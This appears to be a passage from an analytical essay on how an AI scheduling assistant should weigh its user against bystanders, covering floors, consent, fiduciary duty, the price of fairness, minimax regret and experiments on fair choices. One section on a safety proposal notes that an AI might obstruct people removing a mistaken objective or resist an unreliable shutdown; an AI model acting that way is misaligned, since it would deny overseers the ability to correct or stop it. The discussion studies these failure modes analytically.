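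Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried a softer version, in which the agent loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for making them better off. Several agents took turns playing with a doll, and the first could choose where to leave it. When the first agent optimized for the others' average reward, it left the doll close to most of them. When it optimized for the worst case, it minimized the longest distance anyone had to walk. When only losses counted, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made one of the others worse off.

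The last result shows that under a strict floor, one person's small loss can block a large benefit to everyone else. With many bystanders, somebody will nearly always lose a little. The softer version avoids this by replacing the floor with a penalty that benefits can outweigh, but then a large enough benefit to the acting agent can justify harm. A designer could instead let each bystander lose up to a small fixed amount, say a tenth of a bit, though many small losses to the same person could add up.

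A floor also gives the assistant no reason to help the bystander. If the bystander is already trapped when the assistant arrives, and the floor is set at what would happen if the assistant did nothing, the assistant may leave them trapped even when freeing them would make the user no worse off. The rule needs at least a tie-breaker in the bystander's favour.

### Consent

Unlike the colleague, the manager chose to use the assistant and can switch it off. Yang and colleagues stress in their revision that bystanders never consented to being affected, which is a good argument for a floor. People usually need someone's permission to make that person worse off, but the manager doesn't need the colleague's permission to benefit from better scheduling. The lack of consent therefore gives the colleague a strong claim to the 1.5 bits they had, but a much weaker claim to an equal share of what the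 assistant adds.

The argument is weaker if the starting point was unfair, since the colleague never agreed to a calendar full of old bookings either. It also assumes that we can tell users from bystanders, which is often difficult. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. They identified 118 risks, most often in organisations. In about four-fifths of the roles they recorded, the other person was directly involved, such as by sharing the assistant or receiving its messages. Only about a fifth of the roles were those of bystanders in the stricter sense, such as people whose details were in the user's email or whose voices a device picked up.

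The same person can be a user in the morning and a bystander in the afternoon. In a home where several people share an assistant and prefer different temperatures, nobody's preference obviously comes first. In some of the studies, assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the main user and let that person change a request. A rule that puts the user first would then serve the wrong person. Many of the risks Chen and colleagues describe concern private information or confusion about who is speaking, so their review is better evidence that assistants affect bystanders than that assistants reduce anyone's empowerment.

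### Who pays

People buy assistants to get help, so a manager whose assistant keeps giving way to colleagues may replace it with one that doesn't, and the colleagues would then lose the protection the first one gave them. This is a practical reason to give users priority, and the drop in user reward under joint empowerment suggests that the problem is real.

But paying for help doesn't entitle the buyer to impose burdens on others. Someone who hires a removal van is entitled to the driver's time, but not to block the neighbour's drive. The user also doesn't always pay. If the employer bought the scheduling assistant to make the whole office work better, the argument from payment supports the utilitarian sum, or whatever division the employer prefers.

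The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with a similar problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that computer scientists usually think of an agent and the person who sets its objective, while the law also considers the third party with whom the agent deals. If people who send out agents could keep the benefits and refuse liability for the harm, third parties would stop trusting agents and eventually refuse to deal with them. Users as a group therefore have an interest in protecting outsiders. For example, colleagues will stop cooperating with an assistant known for taking every room.

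This reasoning mostly concerns people who choose to do business with an agent. The colleague never made a deal with the assistant and can't refuse to share the building, so they lack the third party's main defence of walking away. Built-in protection is therefore more important for bystanders than for business partners. One practical step drawn from the law is to show whose assistant has booked a room, so that the colleague knows whom to ask.

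### Duties to a client and to others

Professionals owe their clients special loyalty, and some writers want the same for AI. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should act as fiduciaries, who are legally required to act in another person's best interests, as trustees are. At present, an assistant could favour an advertiser over its user without the user knowing. On this view, an assistant that treated its user as just one person among many would be failing at its job.

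However, the proposal is mainly about conflicts between users and companies. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) likewise concentrates on developers who might advance their own interests at the user's expense. It says the conditions for such a duty are clearest where people use a system repeatedly over a long period, as with tutoring assistants and productivity tools. A scheduling assistant fits that description. But a duty that stops a developer from exploiting the manager doesn't determine what the manager may do to the colleague. For that we need to consider society, which Gabriel and Keeling include as a fourth party alongside the AI system, the user and the developer in an account the paper reports.

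Even strong loyalty has limits. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would let a fiduciary assistant share a user's information without permission in extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation. Similarly, a lawyer may argue hard against the other side but may not help a client commit fraud, and engineers' codes commonly put public safety above a client's wishes.

These duties resemble a floor more than a weighted sum. A lawyer works for the client within rules that protect others, rather than counting the opponent's interests at 30% of the client's. But lawyers are allowed to leave the other side much worse off, partly because the other side can have a lawyer too, so a bystander with no assistant needs a higher floor than an opponent in court. If every employee had an equally good assistant, letting the assistants negotiate might be fairer than protecting each person from all the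 others.

On balance, consent and professional duty support putting the user first, provided bystanders keep a minimum level of protection. Giving the user and bystanders equal weight is better justified when people share an assistant, or when an employer or a public body provides it for everyone.

### Setting everyone's zero at the status quo

AI safety researchers have discussed a related rule for a different problem, that of an AI that is uncertain which of several utility functions is the right one. Each utility function v gets a score of zero for what would be expected to happen if the AI shut down. The AI then chooses the policy π that maximises

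min over v of 𝔼[v | π].

Shutting down always scores zero, so the AI acts only if no utility function on the list is expected to lose by it.

If we replace the utility functions with people and the shutdown with the idle assistant, this becomes the egalitarian rule from bargaining theory, which maximises the smallest gain over the reference. In the office, it picks Policy 2. The rule has the same floor as the third position but doesn't put the manager first, because once everybody is above zero it keeps helping whoever has gained least.

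The proposal lets a designer add a main objective, which here could be the user's empowerment. The assistant then maximises the smallest gain plus ε times that objective. In the office, this selects Policy 2 when ε is below 0.2, Policy 4 between 0.2 and 0.5, Policy 3 between 0.5 and 0.8, and Policy 1 above 0.8. The designer can choose how much weight to give the user's empowerment, but a large ε removes the guarantee.

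The original proposal and the discussion of it raise several difficulties, most of which also apply to people:

- *Paralysis.* If one utility function is the exact opposite of another, every gain for one is a loss for the other, and the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. An assistant would face the same problem if two people wanted the same room at the same hour and neither would accept any loss.
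- *Hard cases absorb the effort.* Setting the zeros at the status quo prevents a utility function from dominating just because its numbers are low. But if one is much harder to raise than the others, the AI may spend most of its resources on it. One suggestion is a softer minimum, which also gives some weight to everyone else.
- *Mistaken entries.* An AI might try to stop people from removing a utility function that is on the list by mistake. Defenders reply that the status quo includes people's ability to build a better AI later, so obstructing them would count as a loss. This works only if the later AI's values are already on the list.
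- *An unreliable shutdown.* If the AI has pursued its main objective and then learns that the objective was wrong, it may try to repair the losses it has caused instead of stopping.

The guarantee also depends on what the AI knows. Suppose it sets its policy before it learns which employee will be the user, and each is equally likely. The idle assistant gives each employee 1.75 bits on average and Policy 1 gives 3.5, so Policy 1 appears to harm nobody. But once the roles are fixed, the colleague loses half a bit under Policy 1. The assistant therefore has to check the floor using everything people already know about their own positions.

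When we apply the original rule to people, the AI can no longer gain by learning which utility function is right. Suppose an AI is unsure which of two utility functions is right, and can choose an outcome worth 5 under the first and 0 under the second, the reverse, or a compromise worth 3 under both. If it first makes an observation that identifies the right function three times in four, acting on the result is worth 3.75 on average, which is better than the compromise. With two real people, an observation may reveal more about what each of them wants, but it can't justify ignoring either of them.

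## How much total benefit may protecting one person cost?

Any rule that protects someone may leave a smaller total than the utilitarian sum would. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define that price as the share of the largest possible total that a fair rule gives up:

price = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

In the office, the largest total is 7 bits, under Policy 1. Maximin picks Policy 2, which has a total of 6 bits, so it loses 1/7 of the largest total, or about 14%. Minimax regret picks Policy 3, which loses 0.2 bits, or about 3%, and relative improvement picks Policy 4, which loses 0.7 bits, or 10%.

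The percentage lost depends on the baseline. The two people already get 3.5 bits between them when the assistant is idle, so it can add at most another 3.5. As shares of the most it can add, the losses double to 29%, 6% and 20%.

The price is also based on totals, so it doesn't measure how much each person loses. Under Policy 3 the total falls by only 0.2 bits, but the manager loses a whole bit compared with Policy 1. The fall in the user's reward under joint empowerment was likewise a loss to one person.

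### How high the price can go

Bertsimas and colleagues calculated the worst possible price for proportional fairness, which maximises a product, and for max-min fairness. The second is their name for leximin, applied after rescaling everyone's figures so that each person's best achievable result counts as 1. Their main result makes two assumptions:

- The set of achievable outcomes is compact and convex. In practice this means that gains are limited and that the decision maker can mix any two outcomes, by a lottery or by dividing things finely.
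- Everyone's best achievable result is equally large.

With n people, the price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

For two people, the proportional limit is 1 − (2√2 − 1)/2, or 8.6%, and the max-min limit is 1 − 8/9, or 11.1%. For ten people the limits are 46.8% and 66.9%, and for a hundred they are 81% and 96%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the proportional limit to 6.7% for two people, but by only a tenth of a percentage point for ten.

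Bertsimas and colleagues give an example from communication networks that shows why the price of fairness rises with the number of people. We can restate it with meeting rooms. An office has five rooms. Five employees each need a different room, and four others organise large events that need all five rooms at once. Each person's result is the share of the week in which they get what they need. The assistant reaches the largest total, 5, by giving the first five people their rooms all week and the organisers nothing. Max-min fairness gives all nine people a fifth of the week, for a total of 1.8 and a price of 64%, exactly the limit for nine people. Each hour for an organiser takes an hour from each of the five other people, and max-min fairness keeps making that trade until everyone has an equal share. Proportional fairness gives each organiser a ninth of the week and each of the others five-ninths,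 so its price is only 36%.

Both assumptions matter. Suppose two people want the same room, and splitting the day between them gives each only a twentieth of the benefit of having it all day. Without lotteries, maximin splits the day and loses 90% of the maximum possible total benefit. If the assistant can toss a coin for the room, each person can expect half the benefit of having it all day, so the expected total is no lower than the maximum.

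Policy 2 loses 14% of the maximum total benefit, which is above the 11.1% limit. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the two people in the office have unequal ideal values, 6 and 3 bits, and the assistant can't randomise. Bertsimas and colleagues give a second limit for unequal maxima, which multiplies the fraction 4n/(n + 1)² by the average maximum divided by the largest. For maxima of 6 and 3, the limit rises to 33%.

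That result still measures each person's outcome as a share of their own maximum, so it doesn't limit how much of the total maximin can give up when outcomes are measured in plain bits. In the earlier example with a policy of (60, 2.99), maximin gives up 90% of the total, the kind of sacrifice Harsanyi objected to in 1975. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that even the rescaled rules give up the most when one person has a great deal to gain and everybody else has very little. An assistant with one user and several bystanders could easily be in that position.

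### A limit for minimax regret

Both papers study only proportional and max-min fairness, so neither gives a limit for minimax regret. But if everyone's ideal value is the same, the person with the largest regret also has the lowest level, so minimax regret and maximin protect that person to the same degree, and the limit of 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² applies to both.

When ideals differ, a short argument gives a limit in bits. Let r be the largest regret under the policy that minimax regret selects. No policy has a smaller largest regret, so under the policy with the largest total somebody's regret is at least r. The total regret there is at least r as well. Under minimax regret, each of the n people has a regret of at most r, so the total regret is at most nr. Minimax regret therefore gives up at most

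(n − 1) × r

bits, whether or not the assistant can randomise. In the office, r is 1.2, so the rule could cost at most 1.2 bits, and it actually costs 0.2. Maximin has no such guarantee, since it would give up about 57 bits in the example with a 60-bit policy even though the colleague's regret there is only 0.01.

The guarantee is useful for small groups when r is small. With a thousand people it allows an enormous loss.

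### What fairness cost in refugee resettlement

Worst cases may be rare. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) studies agencies that assign refugees to towns with limited places. A statistical model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each town, and an algorithm tries to maximize total employment.

They illustrate the problem with two groups of 50 people and two towns with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of finding work in the first town and 70% in the second. For group B, the chances are 20% and 10%. Sending all of A to the first town produces 50 jobs on average, 45 of them for A. Under maximin, all of B would go there instead, because B is worse off whichever town it goes to, and the total would fall by 10%, to 45 jobs. Under minimax regret, applied to group averages, a third of A would move to the second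 town. Each group would then be about 3.3 jobs short of its best result, and the total would be 3.3% below the original 50 jobs.

Freund and colleagues tested several definitions of fairness on data from the United States and the Netherlands. Each definition sets a minimum average chance of employment for every group, and the algorithm maximises total employment subject to those minimums. This approach is closer to the floor for bystanders than to maximin. Meeting the minimums lowered total predicted employment by only about 1% to 5%.

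The first algorithm reduced total employment by at most about 1%, but it could fail groups with few members, such as people from a single country. A second algorithm reserves some places so that members of a small group can still get good ones when they arrive late. An assistant that protects people only on average may fail a lone bystander in the same way, because one person is the smallest possible group.

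These losses in total benefit are small partly because the minimums were modest and the agencies had many people and towns to match. An assistant with two rooms has fewer options.

### Who bears the cost of learning

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows what each policy does for each person. If it has to find out by trial, some people will bear the results of the failed trials. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) ask how groups should share that burden. Their main practical example is finding the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm.

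Regret here accumulates during learning. Each time a patient gets a worse option than the best one available to them, the difference adds to their group's regret. But in the office example, regret measures the difference between finished policies and doesn't grow with the number of trials.

In the simplest example, groups A and B can both use option 1. Only A can use option 2, and only B can use option 3. Options 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.7 on average, but the results are noisy. The decision maker has to try option 1 many times to be confident that it is worse than the others. Each trial adds 0.5 to the total regret if A does it and 0.7 if B does, so the total is lowest if A does all the trials.

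Group A gains nothing from this arrangement. Its best option is closer to option 1, so even learning alone it would need about twice as many trials as B to tell the two apart. It still runs all of those trials, and B learns from them without running its own. Baek and Farias call the group whose best option is worst the most disadvantaged. They prove that, in their basic model, any policy that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves this group no better off than if it had learned alone. A standard learning algorithm produces this result without any information about which group is disadvantaged.

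Their remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, where a group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone. The algorithm calculates what share of the trials each group should carry and lets a group try an uncertain option only while it is below its share.

In a simulation of the example with 3,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, the remedy raised total regret by 4.7%. The price of fairness, defined here as the share of the joint benefit of learning together that the groups lost, was 6.5%. Under the long-run formulas, group A would have about 74% of the trials, total regret would be about 10% above the minimum, and the price of fairness would be about 14%. Minimax regret would shift more trials to group B, leaving A with 58%, so that both groups had equal regret. Total regret would then be about 17% above the minimum.

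The loss in total benefit depends heavily on which groups can use which options. In random problems where each group could use about half of ten options, the median loss was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When Baek and Farias gave one group access to all the options and each of the others just two, the median loss rose from 33% with three groups to 52% with fifty.

A scheduling assistant that tests new booking rules could create the same problem. The colleague may lose fewer bits than the manager when a trial fails, because the colleague has fewer to begin with. An assistant that keeps total regret low would then experiment on the colleague and use what it learns to help the manager.

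### One person against a thousand

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two room plans for a building with 1,001 employees, each with an ideal value of 3 bits. The open plan gives everyone their ideal except Dana, who has a regret of 2 bits. The reserved plan gives Dana her ideal but leaves each of the other 1,000 employees with a regret of 1.9 bits.

| Plan | Dana's regret | Regret of each of the others | Largest regret | Total regret |
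| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reserved | 0 | 1.9 | **1.9** | 1,900 |

Minimax regret picks the reserved plan because its largest regret is 1.9 bits rather than 2. That reduction of 0.1 bits lowers the total benefit by 1,898 bits, or 63% of the largest possible total. The general limit on the loss in this case is 1,000 × 1.9 = 1,900 bits, so the loss is almost as large as it can be. The choice would be the same whether there were one other person or a million.

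A lottery reduces the loss, but the number of people still doesn't affect the choice. The assistant minimizes the largest expected regret by picking the reserved plan 51% of the time, which gives everyone an expected regret of about 0.97 bits. It would use the same odds if Dana's interests conflicted with those of a single colleague.

Applying leximin to regrets doesn't help, because the comparison ends at the first step, with 2 against 1.9. If Dana's regret were exactly 1.9, the largest regrets would be equal, the second largest would be 0 and 1.9, and leximin would choose the open plan, which favors the thousand. If her regret were even slightly higher, leximin would choose against them. Under leximin, the number of people affected therefore matters only when regrets tie exactly, which is rare when an assistant estimates people's bits.

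Utilitarians reply that only a sum accounts for how many people are affected. The regrets add up to 2 bits under the open plan and 1,900 under the reserved plan, so the sum strongly favors the open plan. But suppose the reserved plan took only 0.003 bits from each of the thousand people. Each would go from 8 effective options to about 7.98 and would hardly notice, while the open plan would take Dana from 8 to 2. The thousand losses would add up to 3 bits, more than Dana's 2, so the sum would still favor the open plan.

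The utilitarian is right that a rule has to add something across people if every additional person is to count, but it can add the squares of the regrets instead of the bits themselves, as one of Yu's rules does. In the original case, Dana's squared regret is 4 and the others' total 3,610, so the rule picks the open plan. If the others each lose only 0.003 bits, their total falls to 0.009 and the rule protects Dana. It would take more than 444,000 such losses to outweigh hers. Someone who thinks that no number of trivial losses could outweigh Dana's will still object.

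A designer might instead cap the price of fairness, at 5% for example. In the office, this cap would permit Policy 3 and exclude Policies 2 and 4. But in the building, 5% of the total is 150 bits, which is a lot to give up to spare one person a regret of 2. It makes more sense to limit the bits given up for each bit taken off the largest regret. Moving from Policy 1 to Policy 3 gives up a quarter of a bit for each bit taken off, while moving from the open plan to the reserved plan gives up about 19,000. The threshold rules make a similar trade-off between the sum and the worst-off person's level.

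### Counting only claims that are strong enough

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Minimax regret conflicts with the first judgment, and the utilitarian sum conflicts with the second.

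Voorhoeve defends "Aggregate Relevant Claims", a form of limited aggregation. We add up people's claims, but a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if it is relevant, meaning that a person could permissibly put their own weaker claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. For example, someone may perhaps save themselves from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but they may not save their own finger instead.

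We can't determine from bits what a person may permissibly prefer, so a designer would need a substitute. The designer could count a claim only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it. In the building, 1.9 is more than half of 2, so the thousand claims count and the rule favors the open plan. Losses of 0.003 bits don't count, so the rule favors Dana over people with losses that small. In both cases, the rule gives the answer most people would want.

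The answer is less clear when the claims are neither close nor trivial. In the office with a hundred colleagues, each colleague's regret under Policy 3 is 40% of the manager's under Policy 2, so the colleagues' regrets don't count and the assistant picks Policy 3. But if we instead compare what each person would gain or lose by moving from Policy 3 to Policy 2, the manager would lose 2 bits and each colleague would gain 1.2. Each colleague's gain is 60% of the manager's loss, so the colleagues' claims count and the assistant picks Policy 2. The designer has to decide how strong a claim must be to count and what to measure it against.

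The best-known difficulty is the "fatal dilemma" that Joe Horton raised for all views of this kind. Hart describes its two horns in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, and small changes to the half-strength rule are enough to produce either one.

Suppose first that we ignore any claim less than half as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. Two people with claims of 1.5 bits each win against one person with a claim of 2. Now a thousand people with claims of 0.9 join the pair, and 900 people with claims of 0.8 join the single person. The pair should still win, because it gained more people than the other side did, and their claims are stronger. But the claims of 0.9 don't count, because they are less than half of 2, while the claims of 0.8 do count, because they are more than half of 1.5. The pair's side now loses by 3 bits to 722.

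Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side avoids this but creates a different problem. Suppose that on one floor of the building, a person with a claim of 2 bits wins against a person with a claim of 1.9. On another floor, a thousand people with claims of 0.9 win against one person with a claim of 1.5. If the assistant has to decide for both floors together, the thousand claims are too weak compared with the claim of 2 to count. The two sides that won separately then have a total of 2 bits that count, against 3.4 for the other two sides, so both lose.

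An assistant could run into this often, because its software may plan floor by floor one week and for the whole building the next. The sum and minimax regret don't have this problem. If the sides that win two separate decisions each have the larger total, they also have the larger total when the decisions are combined, and the same is true of the strongest claim. Hart argues that Horton's dilemma isn't fatal to limited aggregation, but a designer who uses limited aggregation should still fix in advance which decisions the assistant makes together, since that choice can determine who wins.

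## What people choose when they decide for others

Arguments about these rules often appeal to what most people would accept. Psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people to decide for others, though the participants divided enjoyment, money or harvested trees rather than control.

### One drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked online participants in the United States to imagine managing a hotel. Two guests have said how much they enjoy each of four drinks, and the manager can serve only one drink to both. One table of enjoyment looked like this:

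| Drink | The two guests' enjoyment | Total | Lower value | Rule that picks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | Inequality aversion |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | **5** | Maximin |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | **15** | 4 | Utilitarian sum |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | Highest single value |

The inequality-averse rule multiplies the two guests' shares of the total, so the result is largest when the shares are equal. The rule in the last row depends only on the happier guest's outcome.

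Most tables separate the rules less clearly than this one, because a drink with a high total often also has the highest single value, and a drink whose lower value is high often divides enjoyment evenly. Each participant therefore chose a drink from each of 20 tables. In four tables, every drink had the same total, so the sum could not explain a preference between them. In another four, every drink had the same lower value, so maximin could not explain one. In four more, each rule led to a different drink, and the remaining eight tables were random.

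Gates and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from people's choices to the values that would explain them. Write F_q(o) for drink o's score under rule q, divided by the best score any drink in the table gets under that rule. The model gives drink o the probability

P(o) = exp(Σ_q θ_q F_q(o)) / Σ_o′ exp(Σ_q θ_q F_q(o′)),

where the weights θ_q can't be negative and must add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a participant's choices most probable. Weights from half the participants and half the tables predicted 73% of the other half's choices in the basic version, compared with 25% by chance.

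The weights can make people look more single-minded than they are. The formula predicts that someone who cared only about maximin would choose drink 2 in the table above just 33% of the time. If people choose more consistently than that, the fit shifts weight to the rule that best matches their choices. Someone who cared equally about maximin and the sum would also choose drink 2, and a model fitted to that choice alone would put all the weight on maximin. A fitted weight of 1 on maximin therefore doesn't mean nobody cared about the total.

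The table below gives the share of participants whose choices were best described by maximin, and the weights when the model treats all participants in a version as one person.

| Version | Participants | Best described by maximin | Weight on maximin | Weight on the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 1 | 0 |
| Robot manager, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 1 | 0 |
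| Robot manager, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| Participant is one of the guests | 33 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Two drinks in a row, added up | 24 | 87% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Three drinks in a row, added up | 21 | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| One choice between two-drink totals | 31 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| One choice between three-drink totals | 29 | 83% | 1 | 0 |

Maximin fitted best throughout, but least well when participants knew they were one of the guests without knowing which, as in Rawls's original position. Their choices in that case shifted towards the sum, but the evidence for this shift is weak. A test across all five single-drink versions found no significant difference (p = 0.88), and participants who imagined being a guest had nothing to gain or lose by their choice. Some participants in that case treated the decision as a gamble, and one wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy".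 Harsanyi would have expected this shift, whereas Rawls thought that ignorance of one's position supports maximin.

### Several drinks for the same guests

In a second experiment, participants served the same two guests two or three drinks from the table above. Serving drink 2 twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving drinks 3 and 4 once each gives them 16 and 13, so the worse-off guest gets 13 instead of 10. A manager who applies maximin to each drink separately misses this combination.

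Maximin fitted participants' choices better when Gates and colleagues applied it to each guest's total enjoyment across all the drinks than when they applied it to each drink separately. For the first of two drinks, the pooled weights fell entirely on these totals. In a third experiment, they showed new participants the totals for two or three drinks and asked for a single choice, to check whether having to do the arithmetic had hindered people. Maximin again described most participants' choices best.

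The participants seem to have added up what each guest got over time before comparing the guests, which Heitzig and Potham's formula does not do. This is relevant to an assistant that affects people over many weeks. But the participants could see in advance how many drinks there would be, while an employee who does badly this week may have no assurance that next week will be better.

The experiments also leave open how much total benefit people would give up. No drink had a total above 16, and Gates and colleagues deliberately focused on difficult choices. In the table above, maximin gives up 2 units out of 15, or 13%, which is close to the share it gives up in the office example. Nobody had to choose between a trivial gain for one guest and an enormous loss for the other, the kind of case Harsanyi based his objection on.

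### Would minimax regret have picked a different drink?

Gates and colleagues did not fit a minimax regret model. In their example, minimax regret would have chosen drink 2, as maximin does. Guest A's best option is drink 4, worth 12, and guest B's is drink 3, worth 11. Drink 2 falls 7 short of the best value for guest A and 3 short for guest B. Every other drink has a larger worst shortfall, because drinks 1 and 3 fall at least 8 short for guest A and drink 4 falls 9 short for guest B.

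The two rules agree here partly because the guests' ideal values are nearly equal. A table with unequal ideals can separate the rules without breaking any of the constraints that Gates and colleagues set:

| Drink | Guest A | Guest B | Lower value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 8 |

Maximin picks drink 4, the sum picks drink 1, and minimax regret picks drink 2. The tables and choices from the original experiments are public, so researchers could add minimax regret as a fifth rule and refit the model. They would learn most from the tables where one guest has much more to gain than the other.

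### Choices that separate all three rules

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) had economics students in Berlin choose how to divide real money, in German marks, among three people. Each student chose as person 2, whose payment was the same under every option in the two versions described here, so greed could not affect the choice. The options moved money between person 1, who was richer, and person 3, who was the poorest. Giving more to person 3 raised the total in one version and lowered it in the other.

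| Version and option | Payments to persons 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Largest regret | Chosen by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total rises, A | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Total rises, B | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Total rises, C | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | 17.6 | 2.0 | 6% |
| Total falls, A | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Total falls, B | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Total falls, C | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | 17.6 | 2.0 | 37% |

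When option A was best by both the sum and maximin, 84% of students chose it. When the two rules gave different answers, students split almost evenly between the largest total and the best result for the poorest person. People therefore care about total benefit as well as the worst-off. The decision sheets printed the total for each option, which may have encouraged students to give it weight.

Minimax regret selects option B in both versions of Engelmann and Strobel's experiment, though they were not studying that rule. Only 23 of the 136 students chose B, compared with about 45 if they had chosen at random. Some who chose B when the total fell said they wanted a compromise between efficiency and fairness, which is different from limiting anyone's regret. This is evidence against minimax regret as a description of how people choose, but not strong evidence, because the largest regret under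 option A was only a fifth of a mark higher than under option B. Someone who cared about regret could easily have ignored the difference.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) argued in a later reply, *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, that economics students are unusually fond of large totals. They repeated another of the Berlin divisions, in which each extra mark for the poorest person cost the richest person four. The sum and minimax regret both select the option that gives the poorest person the least, while maximin selects the one that gives them the most. At the University of Munich, 66% of economics students chose the largest total and 23% chose maximin's option, compared with 27% and 58% of other students. In Zurich, the gap between economists and others was smaller but in the same direction, and political views made virtually no difference.

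Fehr and colleagues also used a division in which person 2 received the same lowest amount in every option, so maximin ranked the options equally. Just over half of the non-economists still chose the option with the lowest total, which Fehr and colleagues interpreted as aversion to inequality. But leximin recommends the same option, because that option gives the second-poorest person the most. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether people wanted to reduce inequality or to help the second-poorest person.

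### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

A designer has to choose a rule in advance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) put participants in that position in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies, and 2,101 passed the comprehension tests. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The other three members were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study learned this in advance.

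Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Half knew their field before choosing. The others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) describes its main chart as showing that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their position. These figures are rough, because the same description says the second bar is about half as tall as the first. They do fit the first study, where the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were about nine times as high behind the veil. In the two largest studies, the odds were only 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.

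In the fifth study, the veil had no significant effect. Participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but the principles were labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described. The study was small, but the first was only slightly larger and found a big effect. The descriptions may have helped people think about fairness, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest, or people may have taken the word "disadvantaged" as a hint about which answer sounded fair.

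When asked to explain their choice, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than other participants in four of the five studies. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't merely make them cautious. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and mentions of equality counted as mentions of fairness. Someone who had just chosen to help the disadvantaged would naturally explain the choice in those terms, whatever their actual reason.

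After the harvest, participants imagined playing again from a new position. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have done better under the other principle. Of these, 66% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now have done better under the other principle, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, as did 33% of those who had known their position.

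Participants could not choose minimax regret, but applying it would probably have meant maximising the harvest. Suppose the assistant can add ten trees to the harvest of someone in a dense field or four to that of someone in a sparse one. Helping the disadvantaged person leaves the other ten trees short of their ideal, while maximising the harvest leaves the disadvantaged person only four short. The majority behind the veil therefore seem to have protected the people who had least, even though others had more to lose.

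Participants had only two principles to choose from, so this result doesn't show that people want strict maximin. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles, because earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey found support for maximising average income above a guaranteed minimum. That principle is close to putting the user first while guaranteeing bystanders a minimum.

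### What popular choices can settle

People can prefer an equal division even when an unequal one would be better for everybody. In a study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe that Gates and colleagues discuss, participants shared four items among three people and preferred a division worth 45 to each person to one worth 48, 60 and 52. Gates and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic was too hard. Whatever the explanation, a designer shouldn't build an assistant that wastes benefits in this way just because people made that choice.

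The results also depend on whom researchers ask. A designer would favour the sum after polling economics students in Munich but maximin after polling the other students, and the two polls can't both settle what is fair. Weidinger and colleagues recruited only in the United Kingdom, and they told PsyPost for *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they would like to see whether their results hold in other regions and cultures.

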